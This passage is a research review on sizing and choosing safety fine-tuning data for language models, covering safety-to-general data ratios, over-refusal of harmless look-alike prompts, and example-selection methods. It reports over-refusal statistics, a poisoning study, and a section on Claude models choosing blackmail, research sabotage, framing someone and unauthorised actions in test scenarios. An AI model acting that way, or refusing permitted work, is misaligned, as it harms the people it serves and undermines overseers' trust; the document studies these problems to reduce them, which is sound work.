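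On plain requests, the results weakly suggest that proportion matters more than count. Doubling the general data raised compliance by 1.9 points with 20,000 safety examples and by 1.8 points with 40,000. Doubling both kinds of data brought no consistent improvement. But HarmBench has only about 300 requests, so a difference of 1.9 points is about six responses. Each figure also comes from a single run. The jailbreak test is more precise because it has 2,000 prompts.

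In *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model in six languages on three mixtures. The first had 60,000 general examples and no safety data, the second had 35,457 examples, about 15% of them about safety, and the third had 5,457 examples, all of them about safety. The sizes imply that the second mixture combined the same 5,457 safety examples with 30,000 general ones, so the last two mixtures have the same number of safety examples but very different proportions, about 15% and 100%.

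With the 15% mixture, harmful responses fell from 31.3% to 13.6% after SFT and 14.2% after SFT followed by DPO. A judge also preferred the fine-tuned models' answers to ordinary questions over the original model's in 67% and 71% of comparisons, respectively. Training on the better of two responses to each prompt, rather than a random one, reduced harmful responses by 7.4 points in the 15% mixture and 12.2 points in the safety-only one. The smaller reduction in the 15% mixture weakly suggests that general data dampens the effect of the same safety prompts, but the comparison doesn't isolate the safety data because the mixture's general responses also changed.

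The content of the safety data also mattered when its share was fixed. With 15% safety data and DPO after SFT, the model trained on examples of culture-specific harms gave harmful responses 8.0% of the time when tested on universally recognised harms. The model trained on both kinds of harm did so 12.9% of the time. GPT-4 judged these responses, and human judges may have found more of them harmful. In a smaller sample, GPT-4 rated 11.2% of the SFT model's responses harmful, while human annotators rated 25.6% harmful. The amount of safety data needed to meet a target may therefore depend on the judge.

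The clearest evidence that proportion matters comes from Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues, who mixed safety pairs with general preference pairs in proportions ranging from all safety pairs to all general pairs. More general data lowered safety in every mixture and on every test. They plotted the results against both the total number of pairs and the number of safety pairs. The second plot compares models trained on the same number of safety pairs, so if only count mattered, adding general pairs would have made no difference there.

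Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues recommend leaving general data out of safety training. This makes sense for a short final stage on a model that already has its other skills, but it doesn't help someone who has to teach those skills in the same run. It also risks over-refusal, as their results for the Llama models show.

### Evidence for a near-constant count

Other results suggest that the number of safety examples needed grows much more slowly than the amount of capability data. When Guo and colleagues restored refusals after fine-tuning on Alpaca, they needed only five times as many safety examples (50 instead of 10) for fifty times as much capability data. However, they added the safety examples after the Alpaca training had ended, so the two kinds of data were not mixed in a single run.

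*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of examples needed to plant a narrow behaviour in a model stayed nearly constant as the dataset grew. Refusal is much broader, since a model has to refuse many kinds of request while still answering harmless ones. The finding shows that a tiny share of the data does not by itself prevent learning, but it gives no estimate of how much safety data a mixture needs.

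### Critical mixing ratios and model capacity

A result on factual knowledge suggests instead that proportion matters. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, trained models on synthetic biographies mixed with web text. When biographies made up less than a critical share of the mixture, a model memorised almost none of them, even with long training. Above that share, it quickly memorised many more. The critical share was lower for larger models and followed a power law in model size.

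Their explanation is that a model has limited capacity, and training allocates that capacity wherever it lowers the total loss most.

1. Let the model be able to store M units of information, and let r be the share of biographies in the mixture.
2. Biographies are separate facts, so each unit spent on them lowers the biography loss by about the same amount, a. Its effect on the mixture loss is r·a.
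3. Web text has patterns of very different usefulness. The model learns the most useful ones first, so returns diminish. Suppose the web loss after spending m units is a constant plus A·m^(−α), where A and α are positive numbers. One more unit then lowers the mixture loss by (1 − r)·α·A·m^(−α−1).
4. If the model spends its whole capacity on web text, the last unit is worth (1 − r)·α·A·M^(−α−1). As long as r·a is smaller than this, moving any capacity to biographies would raise the total loss. The best model therefore learns no biographies, and longer training does not change that.
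5. The critical share is where the two values are equal:

r / (1 − r) = (α·A / a) · M^(−α−1)

A larger model has already learned the more useful web patterns, so its last unit of capacity is worth less and the critical ratio of biographies to web text is lower. With α = 0.3, doubling the capacity divides this ratio by about 2.5. The change at the threshold is abrupt. If all the biographies would take up 5% of the model's capacity, learning all of them becomes worthwhile when the ratio is only 7% above the critical value.

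The argument requires that capacity is scarce and that the small source takes up a meaningful amount of it. Neither condition clearly holds for refusals. A biography contains facts that the model can't infer from other biographies, whereas many refusals follow one general rule, which chat models have already learned. Fu and colleagues compared safety instructions on frozen models, and the instructions changed between 9% and 78% of all responses to harmful requests from unsafe to safe. A behaviour that a sentence in the prompt can bring out does not need much new storage. Cao and colleagues found that fine-tuned models still distinguish harmful from harmless requests internally, which supports the same view.

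The earlier experiments on base models also showed no sign of a threshold within the range tested. Harm began to fall at a safety share of 0.5% in Bianchi and colleagues' experiment, and Jiang and colleagues saw a large drop at 1.3%. A threshold could still exist below those shares, or for parts of safety that depend on many separate facts. Recognising copyrighted works, slurs in many languages or the ingredients of particular weapons is more like memorising biographies than learning a general rule. A safety share that works for these on a large model might fail on a small one, though this extrapolates from Gu and colleagues' result.

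### When count governs and when proportion does

The conflicting results may be compatible if the number of safety examples is what matters for behaviours that do not compete with the rest of the data, and their proportion is what matters for behaviours that do. This is an inference from applying the earlier formula for a single training step to a whole run.

Let the mixture contain S safety examples and C capability examples, each with equal weight in the loss. With batches of B examples and E epochs, the run takes E(S + C)/B steps. The weight of the safety data in an average step is S/(S + C), and that of the capability data is C/(S + C). Multiplying the number of steps by the change per step gives

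total change in Lₛ ≈ −(ηE/B) ( S |gₛ|² + C gₛ·g_c )

where η is the learning rate, gₛ and g_c are the safety and capability gradients, and Lₛ is the safety loss. The size of the whole mixture, S + C, has cancelled out.

If the inner product gₛ·g_c is zero, only S remains. Adding capability data makes safety a smaller part of each step but also adds steps, and the two effects cancel. The developer with 200,000 capability examples could then keep the original 1,000 safety examples, provided the number of epochs stays the same. If the developer fixes the number of steps instead, the run will draw fewer safety examples as the capability data grows, and proportion will matter even if the gradients don't conflict.

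If the inner product is negative, every capability example undoes some of the work of the safety examples. The safety loss then falls only while

S/C > −gₛ·g_c / |gₛ|²

which is a condition on proportion. It also becomes harder to meet during training, because the safety gradient shrinks as the model learns to refuse. Let the cosine between the gradients be −k. The safety loss stops falling when

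|gₛ| = k · (C/S) · |g_c|

so the ratio of capability to safety data determines how well the model can learn the behaviour, however long the run. With k = 0.01 and 1,000 safety examples, the safety gradient settles at 0.2 times the capability gradient when there are 20,000 capability examples, and at twice the capability gradient when there are 200,000. Restoring the first value in the larger mixture takes 10,000 safety examples. The calculation treats k and the capability gradient as constant, which real training does not guarantee.

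Several results fit the idea that proportion matters when the other training data competes with the safety examples. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues found that proportion mattered with general preference pairs, which plausibly compete with refusals because they reward full, helpful answers. Guo and colleagues added safety examples after the harmless run, when no other data competed with them, and a small number was enough. In Lyu and colleagues' experiment, safety data protected the model better against direct requests, which look nothing like mathematics problems, than against GSM-Danger, whose prompts begin the way GSM8K had trained the model to answer. But GSM-Danger also differs from the safety examples, so poor coverage could explain the same result. Testing harmful requests that resemble neither the mathematics nor the safety examples would help distinguish the two explanations.

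Jiang and colleagues' comparison fits less well. Plain harmful requests have the same form as ordinary instructions, so general data might compete with refusing them, while little in that data resembles elaborate jailbreaks. That would explain why proportion seemed to matter slightly for plain requests and count for jailbreaks. But Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues also tested jailbreaks and found that general data did reduce safety. The results may differ because the two groups used different training methods or different general data.

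Qi and colleagues' runs with safety examples mixed into Alpaca are harder to explain with either account, because quadrupling both the number of safety examples and their ratio to capability data brought no improvement. Something other than quantity, such as the kind of safety examples or the training method, must have limited those runs.

The inference suggests that a developer adding capability data to a mixture should first measure the inner product between the safety gradient and the gradient of the new data, then decide how much safety data to add. The developer can reuse the held-out batches used to track the safety share of the gradient. Because the gradient of a well-learned refusal is close to zero, the measurement should include harmful prompts on which the model still sometimes fails. If the inner product is near zero for a new set of mathematics problems, the existing safety examples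 may be enough. If it is clearly negative for a new set of conversations, it is safer to start with the old ratio of safety data and check for over-refusal as the number of safety examples rises. To find out whether the choice was right for a particular model, the developer needs runs that vary count and proportion separately.

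## Balancing refusals with harmless requests

After training with 2,000 safety examples, Bianchi and colleagues' model refused more than half of the harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones. Using fewer refusals would reduce this problem but make the model somewhat less safe. A developer can instead add harmless requests that look harmful, paired with helpful answers. These look-alikes, such as a question about how to kill a computer process, are also safety data because they teach the model when not to refuse. The developer therefore has to decide how many refusals, how many look-alikes and how much general capability data to include.

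### How topic words come to trigger refusals

Suppose a mixture contains only refusals of harmful requests and helpful answers to ordinary ones. Words such as "kill" and "steal" then appear almost only in requests that the model should refuse, so they predict refusal about as well as harmful intent does. A toy model shows what follows. Let the log-odds of refusing be

z = b + w₁·T + w₂·H

where T is 1 if the request has a dangerous-sounding topic, H is 1 if its intent is harmful, and both are otherwise 0.

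1. Harmful requests have both features and ordinary requests have neither. The weights w₁ and w₂ therefore receive the same gradient at every step, and if they start equal they stay equal.
2. Suppose the trained model refuses 99% of harmful requests and 1% of ordinary ones. The log-odds are then 4.6 and −4.6, so b is −4.6 and each weight is 4.6.
3. A look-alike has the topic without the intent. Its log-odds are −4.6 + 4.6 = 0, so the model refuses half of all look-alikes.
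4. More general data mainly lowers b. If the model refuses only 0.1% of ordinary requests but still 99% of harmful ones, it refuses 24% of look-alikes.
5. Look-alikes with helpful answers give the two weights different gradients. They push w₁ down, and the harmful requests then push w₂ up.

These percentages are only illustrative, because a real language model has many more features and has already learned something about intent. But experiments support the mechanism. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, fine-tuned four models on 256 harmful requests. They put a refusal statement, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", only in the roughly 51 responses to requests containing one chosen word. The other responses just explained the danger. They repeated this for "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" and "shoot", then tested the models on 50 harmless requests for each word.

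Compliance with harmless requests containing the chosen word fell in all 20 combinations of model and word, compared with training without refusal statements. On Llama-3.1-8B, it fell from 88% to 72% for "shoot". Some of the effect spread to other words. Compliance with the "money" requests fell from 60% to 36% when "money" was the chosen word, and to 42% when any other word was chosen.

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, use gradients to explain why refusals spread from harmful prompts to harmless look-alikes. Training a model to refuse one prompt changes its tendency to refuse another roughly in proportion to a similarity score, computed from the gradients of the model's output scores on the two prompts. They fine-tuned three models on 20,000 Alpaca examples and 1,000 refusals. The similarity score between harmful prompts and look-alikes was high and barely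 changed during training, so refusals of both rose together. The two larger models gave safe responses to over 90% of harmful prompts but refused over 20% of look-alikes. The similarity measurements used only 25 prompts of each kind.

### Look-alikes compared with general data

General data does little to teach a model to separate a request's topic from its intent. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, used GPT-4o to remove the harmful part of each training request. A request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about retrieving them legally. An uncensored version of Llama 3 8B refused 3.6% of these rewritten requests before safety training and 100% after training on refusals alone. With general data weighted 0.8 in the loss and refusals 0.2, the model still refused 71%.

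Xue and colleagues then replaced about 22,000 Alpaca examples with 248 look-alikes made from the harmful training requests.

| Test on the Llama model | Before safety training | Refusals and Alpaca | Refusals and look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of harmless prompts (OR-Bench, hard set) | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Refusal of mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Compliance with harmful prompts (SORRY-Bench) | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

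The comparison probably overstates the advantage of look-alikes because its baseline is unusually weak. The baseline model refuses nearly every school mathematics problem after training on 22,000 everyday instructions, whereas Lu and colleagues used a similar amount of Alpaca data and saw far less over-refusal.

In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) studied how to make a model refuse requests for political manipulation while still answering factual questions about politics. Training Qwen3-8B on refusals alone raised refusal of the targeted requests from 9.5% to 84.8%, but it also raised over-refusal on XSTest, a set of 250 harmless prompts with dangerous-sounding wording, from 2% to 74%. In a separate comparison, they added pairs of requests that shared a topic but differed in intent. Over-refusal on the harmless half of new pairs fell from 32.9% to 4.2%,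 while refusal of the harmful half fell only from 91.9% to 87.7%. The compared datasets were not perfectly matched, so the pairing may not explain the whole improvement.

López-Ávila and colleagues also reduced over-refusal on XSTest from 15.2% to 5.2% by replacing helpful answers from an outside dataset with checked answers from the model itself.

Adding a few harmless look-alikes from an unrelated source may help much less. Lu and colleagues added the 250 XSTest prompts, with helpful answers, to their mixture of 21,000 examples. Compliance with OR-Bench's harmless prompts rose from 34% to 53% on Qwen2.5-7B but stayed at 59% on Llama-3-8B. Even on the XSTest prompts they were trained on, the three models complied only 74% to 84% of the time. There was one look-alike for every four refusals, and unlike Xue and colleagues' look-alikes, these were not derived from the harmful training requests.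 Either difference could explain the weaker result.

Lu and colleagues increased compliance with harmless requests further by using the same prompts before safety training, in a stage that made the model's internal activations for harmful prompts and harmless look-alikes more distinct. Compliance on OR-Bench reached 71% for Qwen2.5-7B and 85% for Llama-3-8B. Safety changed little, but scores on several knowledge tests fell slightly.

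### General data in the Manacá-1B safety stage

General data can still reduce over-refusal, as the toy model predicts. Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) tested this in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, using a Brazilian Portuguese model with 1.72 billion parameters. After ordinary SFT on 291,223 examples, they trained the model in a short, separate safety stage on a mix of refusals, helpful answers to harmless requests and general data.

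In an early version of this stage, Menezes and colleagues expanded the set of harmful prompts from 50 to 465, which produced 1,539 refusals, but kept the general data at 200 examples. General data fell from about 49% of the mixture to 10.6%, and over-refusal nearly doubled to 50%. Raising the general data to 1,700 examples reduced over-refusal to 23.5%. Raising the helpful examples from 145 to 280, with extra copies of examples about people in crisis, reduced it to 11.8%.

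They then ran a controlled scan of six runs, fixing the refusals at 1,539 and the helpful examples at 280 while raising the general share from 10% to 60%. The table shows five of these runs, with counts and refusal shares calculated from the fixed amounts.

| General share | General examples | Refusal share | Over-refusal (34 prompts) | Refusal of harmful requests (16 prompts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
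| 10% | 202 | 76% | 32.4% | 100% |
| 30% | 780 | 59% | 14.7% | 100% |
| 40% | 1,213 | 51% | 8.8% | 93.8% |
| 50% | 1,819 | 42% | 5.9% | 87.5% |
| 60% | 2,729 | 34% | 11.8% | 93.8% |

Menezes and colleagues recommend a general share of 40%. The fall in over-refusal between 10% and 50% is probably real, since the 95% confidence intervals are about 19–49% and 2–19%. The rise at 60% is only two prompts, and the differences in safety are one or two. Each setting also had a single run, so chance differences in training could account for some of the pattern. The number of training steps also changed with the general share. Because the number of epochs was fixed, the 60% run had more than twice as many steps as the 10% run.

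The recommended share does not apply to a large joint mixture. Refusals made up at least a third of every mixture in the scan, whereas the whole safety category in Tülu 3 was 11.8% of examples. A mixture that large already has plenty of general data, and adding harmless requests that resemble harmful ones is the more obvious way to reduce over-refusal.

### Equal numbers of refusals and look-alikes

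In *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested how many refusals and harmless look-alikes to use in a separate safety stage without general data. They started from Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on Alpaca. They first varied the number of harmful requests with safe responses from 600 to 1,800. Unsafe responses fell from 2.75% to 1.00% with 1,000 examples and 0.85% with 1,200, then levelled off at 0.70%.

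Next, they combined 1,000, 1,200 or 1,400 of these examples with 600 to 1,400 look-alikes. To make the look-alikes, Gemini 3.0 Flash rewrote harmless prompts until a separate safety classifier flagged them. The same Gemini model, with different instructions, then checked that they were still harmless. With 1,200 refusals, the results were:

| Look-alikes | Over-refusal | Unsafe responses |
|---|---|---|
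| 0 | 12.0% | 0.85% |
| 600 | 4.0% | 1.45% |
| 800 | 2.8% | 1.45% |
| 1,000 | 2.8% | 1.10% |
| 1,200 | 1.4% | 1.10% |
| 1,400 | 1.8% | 1.20% |

Li and colleagues chose 1,200 of each, but nearby amounts gave almost the same results. The difference between 1.4% and 1.8% is two of the 500 validation prompts.

The harmless look-alike requests in the validation set came from the same process as those in the training set, which made the test easy. Over-refusal was much higher on outside benchmarks. The table compares three training sets of 2,400 examples, with unsafe responses averaged over six test sets and over-refusal over five.

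| Training set | Unsafe responses | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals only | 2.1% | 56.5% |
| Look-alikes only | 27.4% | 18.1% |
| 1,200 of each | 4.4% | 27.7% |

Both kinds of data were clearly necessary. But a search that used outside benchmarks might have settled on more look-alikes than 1,200.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested the idea in a joint mixture using *FalseReject*, a set of about 15,000 training look-alikes. They fine-tuned five base models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on 12,000 general examples and 1,300 look-alikes, a ratio of about 90 to 10. The answers to the look-alikes address the safe reading of each request and warn about the unsafe one. With general data from Tülu 3, the models went from answering 57–70% of FalseReject's own test prompts acceptably to answering 96–99%. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model improved less on OR-Bench, from 44.6% to 64.7%,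 and its safety scores did not fall.

These models received more safety data than the 90:10 ratio indicates. If Zhang and colleagues sampled Tülu 3 evenly, the 12,000 general examples already included about 1,400 from its safety category. That would explain why the models handled most harmful requests safely before the look-alikes were added, and it would make the mixture closer to Li and colleagues' equal numbers than it first appears.

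Zhang and colleagues also used general data made up of reasoning traces, which had taught the models little about safety. Adding look-alikes raised the Llama model's safety score on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, from 17% to 100%, and its OR-Bench score from 98% to 100%. However, a safe partial answer counts as a success on both harmful and harmless prompts, so a model that answered everything cautiously and partially could score 100% on both. These results therefore don't show that the Llama model learned to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones.

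### Refusal statements and rationales

The wording of the refusals also affects how many look-alikes a model refuses. Kim and Kim separated the refusal statement from the rationale, which explains why the request is harmful. They trained models on either part or both, using 256 to 2,048 safety examples alongside 1,024 from Alpaca. Over-refusal on Llama-3.1-8B was:

| Safety examples | Statement only | Statement and rationale | Rationale only |
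|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 54% | 60% | 35% |
| 512 | 68% | 63% | 29% |
| 1,024 | 75% | 64% | 33% |
| 2,048 | 82% | 66% | 34% |

The judge counted any disclaimer as a refusal, so these rates are higher than a looser test would give. The other three models also refused least with rationales alone. With 2,048 examples, the four models' over-refusal rates were 34–44% with rationales alone and 52–66% with both parts.

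Removing the statement sometimes made the model slightly less safe. With 512 examples, Mistral-7B complied with 12% of the requests in one harmful test set after training on rationales alone, compared with 3% after training on rationales and statements. With 256 examples, the two versions were about equally safe against jailbreaks.

A repeated opening seems to contribute to over-refusal even when it isn't a refusal. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" before every rationale, over-refusal on Llama rose from 35% to 55%. Using 15 different refusal statements instead of the original wording reduced over-refusal from 60% to 45%. Over-refusal was also lower with rationales that named the requested action (25%) than with generic ones (37%).

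### Setting the three amounts

These results suggest setting refusals first, then look-alikes, then general data.

1. With a provisional amount of general data in place, add refusals until compliance with held-out harmful requests levels off. Li and colleagues reached that point at about 1,000 to 1,200 examples, but harder jailbreaks may need more. Give reasons specific to each request and vary the opening.
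2. Make look-alikes from the harmful training requests by keeping the topic and changing the intent. Start with one per refusal and add more until over-refusal levels off on a benchmark from another source. Then retest harmful requests, because look-alikes can slightly weaken refusals.
3. In a separate safety stage, try general shares around 40% to 50%. In a joint mixture, the skills that the model needs largely determine the amount of general data. If that data weakens refusals, increase refusals and look-alikes together.
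4. If the number of refusals changes later, adjust the other two amounts and repeat both tests. Telling 6% over-refusal from 12% takes about 350 harmless prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, or fewer with a paired test on the same prompts.

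## Choosing the safety examples

Experiments on the amount of safety data usually treat the examples as interchangeable. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 instead kept the number of examples fixed and varied which ones were included. With well-chosen examples, a model usually needed somewhat fewer of them, but a poor selection could leave it less safe than training with no safety data.

### Response type and harm category

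*Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (Pham, Thalanki and colleagues, 2025) proposed behaviour-aware sampling, which selects examples by the type of response and the category of harm. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B with LoRA on 20,000 Alpaca examples plus 50 to 1,000 of the 2,483 examples that Bianchi and colleagues had built. A classifier sorted this pool of 2,483 into four types: refusals of harmful requests, safe answers to harmful requests, refusals of harmless requests, and answers to harmless requests. When the researchers added 50 examples of one type at a time, refusals of harmful requests reduced harm the most.

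A language model first labelled each example with a harm category, so that the selection could cover different harms. One method then drew equal numbers at random from every category. Another compared embeddings, which are vectors that represent a text's meaning, and took the examples most similar to a reference set for each category. The table shows both methods restricted to refusals of harmful requests. The harm score is an average over 700 harmful prompts on a scale from 0 to 4, and was 2.37 without safety data.

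| Safety examples | Random choice | Equal numbers per category | Most similar to each category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.16 | 2.07 | 2.06 |
| 100 | 1.84 | 1.59 | 1.39 |
| 150 | 1.48 | 1.19 | 1.44 |
| 250 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| 500 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.52 |

Pham and colleagues report that 0.05% additional data reduces harmfulness by up to 41%, and repeat the claim in the conference version, *How to Fine-Tune Safely on a Budget* (2025). The only result that matches is a harmfulness score of 1.39 with 100 examples, compared with 2.37 without any safety data. But 100 examples are 0.5% of 20,000, ten times the stated amount. Choosing 100 examples at random would have achieved about half of the reduction, and the improvement over random choice is 24.5%. This result comes from a single run, and the same method did slightly worse with 150 examples.

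Drawing equal numbers at random from each category gives a more reliable estimate, because Pham and colleagues averaged the scores over several draws. Interpolating between these scores suggests that about 135 random examples would match 100 selected ones, 205 would match 150, and 325 would match 250. Selection therefore reduced the number of examples needed by about a quarter. By 500 examples, the difference was smaller than the uncertainty. On four other models, selecting 50 or 100 examples gave harm scores 3% to 17% lower than choosing them at random.

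Rewriting responses may be a cheaper way to improve a safety set than searching for good examples. Pham and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write refusals for about 3,000 harmful requests from BeaverTails, a large collection of questions and answers labelled for safety. This cost about $0.70. Models trained on samples of these refusals complied with fewer harmful requests than models trained on question-answer pairs already labelled safe in BeaverTails. The requests in the two sets also differed, so the responses may not explain the whole improvement.

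### How DataRx estimates what a model lacks

Behaviour-aware sampling selects the same examples for every model, even if one model already refuses most of the requests. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model learns more from the requests it answers unsafely. They gave three chat models harmful requests from Aegis, another safety dataset, and separated the requests each model refused from those it answered unsafely. They then paired every request with the same one-sentence refusal, so that the two training sets differed only in their requests. For all three models, training on the requests the model had answered unsafely led to lower harmful compliance than training on those it had refused.

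DataRx replaces this two-way split with a score called "missingness", which is how much stronger the refusal signal is in the dataset's response than in the model's own response. The method estimates this score from the model's internal activations.

1. Take 100 refusals and 100 harmful answers to harmful requests, spread over 20 categories. Run them through the model and record the activations at the final token in every layer.
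2. In each layer l, average the activations over the refusals to get a refusal centre rₗ, and over the harmful answers to get a compliance centre cₗ.
3. For any request and response d, with activations hₗ(d), compute the refusal score

   sₗ(d) = cos(hₗ(d), rₗ) − cos(hₗ(d), cₗ)

   and average it over all layers to get R(d). A higher value means that the activations are closer to those of a refusal.
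4. For each candidate safety example, have the model write its own response to the request. Missingness is R for the dataset's response minus R for the model's response.
5. Rank the candidates by missingness and add the top K to the capability data. Only refusals of harmful requests are eligible. Although Zhang and colleagues call this sampling, there is no random draw.

For a question about defacing Mount Rushmore, the dataset's refusal scored 0.14 and the model's own answer scored −0.10, so missingness was 0.24. For a question about robbing the Louvre, the model already refused as clearly as the dataset's response did, and missingness was −0.02. The lowest-ranked example shown, about slipping an insect into someone's food, had a missingness of −0.27 because the dataset's supposedly safe response offered to help. Low missingness can therefore mean either that the model already refuses or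 that the dataset's response is bad.

### How much the source of the data matters

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned three chat models on seven tasks, including mathematics, medical questions, code and translation. They added about 70 to 100 safety examples in total, one for every 100 task examples. The table gives harmful compliance averaged over the seven tasks and three tests.

| Model | No safety data | BeaverTails, random | BeaverTails, DataRx | Aegis, random | Aegis, DataRx |
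|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 20.2% | 59.2% | 13.7% | 7.5% | 4.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 19.1% | 50.1% | 12.3% | 13.8% | 4.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 78.8% | 88.3% | 62.4% | 37.8% | 30.0% |

Random BeaverTails examples made every model less safe than no safety data did. DataRx reversed this, but much of the improvement probably came from excluding bad responses. When Zhang and colleagues instead drew refusals evenly from each harm category, as in behaviour-aware sampling, Llama's compliance fell from 59.2% to 27.9%. This simpler method doesn't estimate what the model lacks, but it achieved about two thirds of DataRx's improvement. On Aegis, DataRx was only 1 to 3 points better.

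A separate test suggests that selecting examples for the refusal behaviour the model lacks helps modestly. Zhang and colleagues ranked examples by the refusal score of the dataset's response alone, then by the difference between that score and the model's. Ranking by the difference lowered average compliance by 0.9 to 5.1 points. These gains are small given the inconsistencies in the paper's results. For example, it reports both 13.7% and 17.2% for DataRx with BeaverTails on Llama.

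The choice of dataset often mattered more than the choice of examples within it. Random examples from Aegis made Llama and Mistral safer than the best examples from BeaverTails did, and made Qwen almost as safe.

Adding more safety examples from a poor source can make a model less safe. Zhang and colleagues varied the ratio of safety data while fine-tuning on the GSM8K mathematics problems. Safety deteriorated as the share of randomly chosen BeaverTails examples grew. With only one safety example per 100 task examples, Llama complied with 67.7% of harmful requests, compared with 31.0% without safety data. Selecting examples by missingness reduced this deterioration.

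A small amount of Aegis data greatly reduced compliance. At the same ratio, compliance on Llama fell to 5.4% with random examples and 0.9% with DataRx. Adding more data sometimes raised compliance again, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to overfitting on a narrow range of risks. For DataRx, another possible cause is that a larger selection includes lower-ranked, weaker examples. Over-refusal generally rose as safety improved, so the mixture still needs harmless examples that resemble harmful ones.

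Simple proxies for quality can also be a very poor way to choose examples. Choosing the longest responses in Aegis gave an average compliance of 53.7% on Llama, compared with 7.5% for choosing at random. This may be because long responses in a safety dataset are more often answers than refusals. A developer can check for this by reading a sample of the responses before adding more.

### Ethical advice compared with test-like scenarios

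Some safety behaviours involve more than refusing a request. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studies Anthropic's Claude models in fictional scenarios where the model is an agent with a goal and tools. Each scenario includes an unethical way to reach the goal. The main measure is how often the model chooses that option, averaged over three tests that involve blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the unethical option 22% of the time.

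The obvious remedy was to train on similar scenarios in which the model behaved well. Kutasov and colleagues generated about 10,000 of these, totalling 30 million tokens, and kept only responses that avoided the unethical option. They then tried to improve the responses by including instructions about ethics during generation and removing those instructions before training. The new responses discussed the ethical issue more often.

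| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Unethical actions |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 0 | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, filtered for good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, responses with ethical reasoning | about 29 million | 3% |
| Test-like scenarios, responses with ethical reasoning | about 85 million | 1% |
| Conversations giving ethical advice | 3 million | about 1% |

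In the advice conversations, the user faces the dilemma and Claude only gives advice. In one, a security architect for a power grid asks whether to let automated defences act on more of the network without human approval. Claude declines to name a threshold, explains the risks on both sides, and suggests that operations staff and executives make the decision.

The advice set matched the largest test-like set with about 1/28 of the tokens. This depended on the final step of making the dataset, in which Claude rewrote each response to follow the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should think and behave. Without this step, the rate of unethical actions was 19%, close to the original 22%. Leaving out an earlier step that improved the prompts raised the rate only to 2%.

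*Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account from Anthropic, hypothesises that the advice data works because it teaches ethical reasoning as well as correct answers. The results fit this explanation, but rewriting a response can also change its tone, detail and firmness. An experiment that removed only the reasoning would test the explanation more directly. The 28-fold saving comes from further training of a finished chat model, so it may not hold for a mixture dominated by capability data.

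The advice data also seemed to work better outside the three tests. The model trained on it had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on an older version of Anthropic's broader automated assessment, ahead of models trained on either the smaller or the larger set of test-like data. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on the test-like scenarios, almost never resorted to blackmail but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Training on scenarios that resemble a test can therefore improve the test score more than it improves behaviour elsewhere.

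Anthropic says that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the original test. Those scores reflect many changes to training. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that later Claude models still took unauthorised actions in newly designed scenarios.

### Whether safety examples should resemble the task

A common recommendation is to write safety examples in the same format as the capability data. Zhang and colleagues tested a method that uses Llama 2 13B to rewrite safety examples in the prompt format and style of the task. With Aegis data, this lowered average harmful compliance from 7.5% to 6.1% on Llama, from 13.8% to 9.6% on Qwen and from 37.8% to 30.1% on Mistral. The reductions were larger with BeaverTails, but the rewriting may also have repaired bad responses in that dataset.

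Matching may help because it covers gaps like the one Lyu and colleagues found, where plainly worded refusals protected less well against harmful requests that began like mathematics problems.

Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, found the opposite for a model that is later fine-tuned separately. They first trained base models on 52,000 general conversations together with 1,000 or 5,000 safety examples. They chose the safety examples from a pool of about 7,700 by how similar the examples' activations were to those of a later task. They then fine-tuned the model on that task alone. The harmless tasks were Alpaca and SAMSum, a set of chat conversations to summarise. The table gives harmful compliance after the second run.

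| Model and later task | 5,000 most similar | 5,000 random | 5,000 least similar | All 7,700 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, Alpaca | 44.7% | 41.3% | 39.7% | 32.3% |
| Llama 2 7B, SAMSum | 39.0% | 36.7% | 35.7% | 29.7% |
| Llama 2 13B, Alpaca | 52.8% | 53.3% | 48.7% | 38.0% |
| Llama 2 13B, SAMSum | 80.3% | 76.3% | 70.0% | 53.3% |

The least similar examples led to lower compliance than the most similar ones in all 24 comparisons with harmless tasks, although most of the differences between subsets are small for a test of about 300 prompts. The comparisons covered four models, both subset sizes and, for the 7B Llama, two added defences. The gap was at most about 10 points on the Llama models and reached 20 points in one comparison on Gemma 2 2B.

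Quantity still mattered more than similarity in this table. Using the whole pool was safer than using any subset of 5,000, even though the whole pool included the examples most similar to the task. The exception was when Hsiung and colleagues also added safety data to the later run, at 3% of the task data. The 7B model then complied with 17.3% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on Alpaca if its first run had used the least similar 5,000 examples, and 21.7% if it had used the whole pool.

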